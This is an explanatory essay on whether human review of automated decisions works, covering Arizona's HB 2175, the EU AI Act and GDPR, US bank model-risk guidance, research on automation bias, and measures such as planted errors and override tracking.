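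Arizona has since passed a law on this kind of review, *House Bill 2175* (2025). Before an insurer may deny a provider's claim as not medically necessary, "the medical director shall individually review the denial". According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, this requirement also covers direct denials of prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment. The director must also use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, according to the same summary. The law took effect on July 1, 2026.

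Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) welcomes the law as one of the first in the US to stop insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. An earlier version of the bill said that AI may not be used to deny a claim. The provisions in the final summary don't mention AI, which is an advantage because they also cover a simple program like Cigna's. But the word "solely" weakens them, because a director who looks at a recommendation for ten seconds, glances at the diagnosis and signs could claim to have relied on both. The summary includes no minimum time per case, limit on caseload or duty to measure how often the directors disagree with the recommendations. A regulator could still ask for time stamps, which would make it hard to describe a 1.2-second review as individual.

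### Oversight rules in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements cover most of what the caseworker with 72 seconds per file lacked, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

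*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to software that reads prostate scans. The software would send uncertain scans to manual review. Its users could also override any result and pass the scan to a radiologist, for example when the image is poor. They would record why they did so. They would also need to understand how hospitals diagnose prostate cancer, because someone who knows only the software can't tell when a result is implausible.

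After the postponement in July 2026, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes decisions about public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the main European rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, and *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* explains that it gives people a right to human intervention in them. But if a person takes part before the decision is final, the article does not apply. An organization could be tempted to add a token reviewer to escape the rule. European data-protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count, so somebody again has to determine what the reviewer really does.

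Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons found in the experiments on automation bias. He also argues that because the policies make oversight look adequate, they let governments adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the human overseer. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it before the agency goes ahead.

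Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument about healthcare in a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* on June 6, 2026. According to the summary in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they argue that human review works more as "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They say that clinicians lack the time to question outputs, and that a single reviewer who sees one patient at a time is badly placed to notice harm to a particular group. They propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the work of law professor Nicholson Price, who also argues that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians.

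One good reply from defenders of human review is that rules can demand more than a person's presence. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to reverse an output. This only partly answers Green, because the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could train its caseworkers and let them reverse outputs without ever finding out whether they do it well.

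The other reply is that imperfect review can still prevent serious harm. An official with access to payslips could have stopped many of Robodebt's false debts even while missing others. By the break-even formula, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors does more good than harm when most outputs are wrong. This is a strong argument for reviewing dubious outputs, but it doesn't justify using a system that produces so many. Requiring evidence before deployment, as Green does, would have helped more with Robodebt because the calculation itself was flawed. The two approaches are compatible, and an agency that relies on caseworkers should have to publish how many errors they catch.

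### Revised guidance for US banks

US bank regulators have long put more weight on people who challenge the model than on people who approve individual outputs. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other regulators on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organization to get a model changed. Somebody with the standing to change the threshold or withdraw the model can help everyone it would have flagged wrongly, whereas a caseworker who cancels one bad flag helps one claimant.

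The new guidance is narrower than this principle suggests. It excludes generative AI, agents and simple rule-based software, so it probably wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance.

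Regulators have begun to fill the gap for newer systems. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether people remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down AI agents. On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The framework discusses controls that include human approval of consequential decisions, but it creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. An examiner could reasonably ask a bank what share of errors its reviewers catch and how many minutes they spend on each approval, since approval alone would not have distinguished careful review from Cigna's.

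### Measures that might improve review

The most obvious defense against automation bias is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's output. In the X-ray study, participants gave their own answer first and lost only 4.8 points to wrong feedback, which is consistent with this defense working. But because every participant answered first, the study can't show that doing so reduced the damage. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the order directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first makes people more independent, which is useful when the AI is weak or the reviewer is skilled, but it can also make them reject good advice.

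If the benefits agency sends caseworkers only flagged files, they know the system's answer before they open one. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in some unflagged files and hide which are which until the caseworker had written down an opinion.

Planted errors are outputs the agency deliberately makes wrong to see whether reviewers notice. Airports do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If caseworkers catch 16 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 55%. Planting errors is a sound way to measure review if the errors resemble real ones and somebody removes them before any letter goes out. It is less certain to keep reviewers alert, because they may learn to recognize the planted files. The agency also needs to know how often caseworkers overturn correct answers. If that rate is near 2%, estimating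 it takes several hundred correct cases.

Limits on caseload have plausible but indirect support. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that high workload, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that measures against it can reduce it but not reliably remove it. This supports setting a limit but doesn't show what it should be. An agency can find its own limit by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at different caseloads, such as 10 and 20 files a day.

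The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis of people and AI, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. A list of the mismatched earnings figures would meet that condition, but a chart of 40 weighted factors probably would not.

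Another option is to show reviewers how confident the model is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomized trial in which physicians learn how accurate the language model is in general and see a color-coded confidence signal for each case. Such signals can direct attention to doubtful answers, but when the model is confident and wrong, a green signal may give the physician another reason to accept the error.

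Tracking overrides is the best-supported way to find out which reviewers help. Angelova and colleagues did this with real bail decisions, though they did not test whether judges improve when they see their own record. Some patterns should worry an agency even without full investigations. Only 16 of the month's 50 flags were right, so if a caseworker with ten randomly assigned flags confirms all of them, the chance that all ten are right is less than one in a million.

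A high override rate can also reveal a problem with the system. If caseworkers cancel two-thirds of the flags month after month, and full investigations show that the cancellations are usually right, the agency should change the threshold or retrain the model rather than keep paying people to correct the same mistakes. Fewer claimants would then face needless questions, and caseworkers would have more time for the remaining flags.
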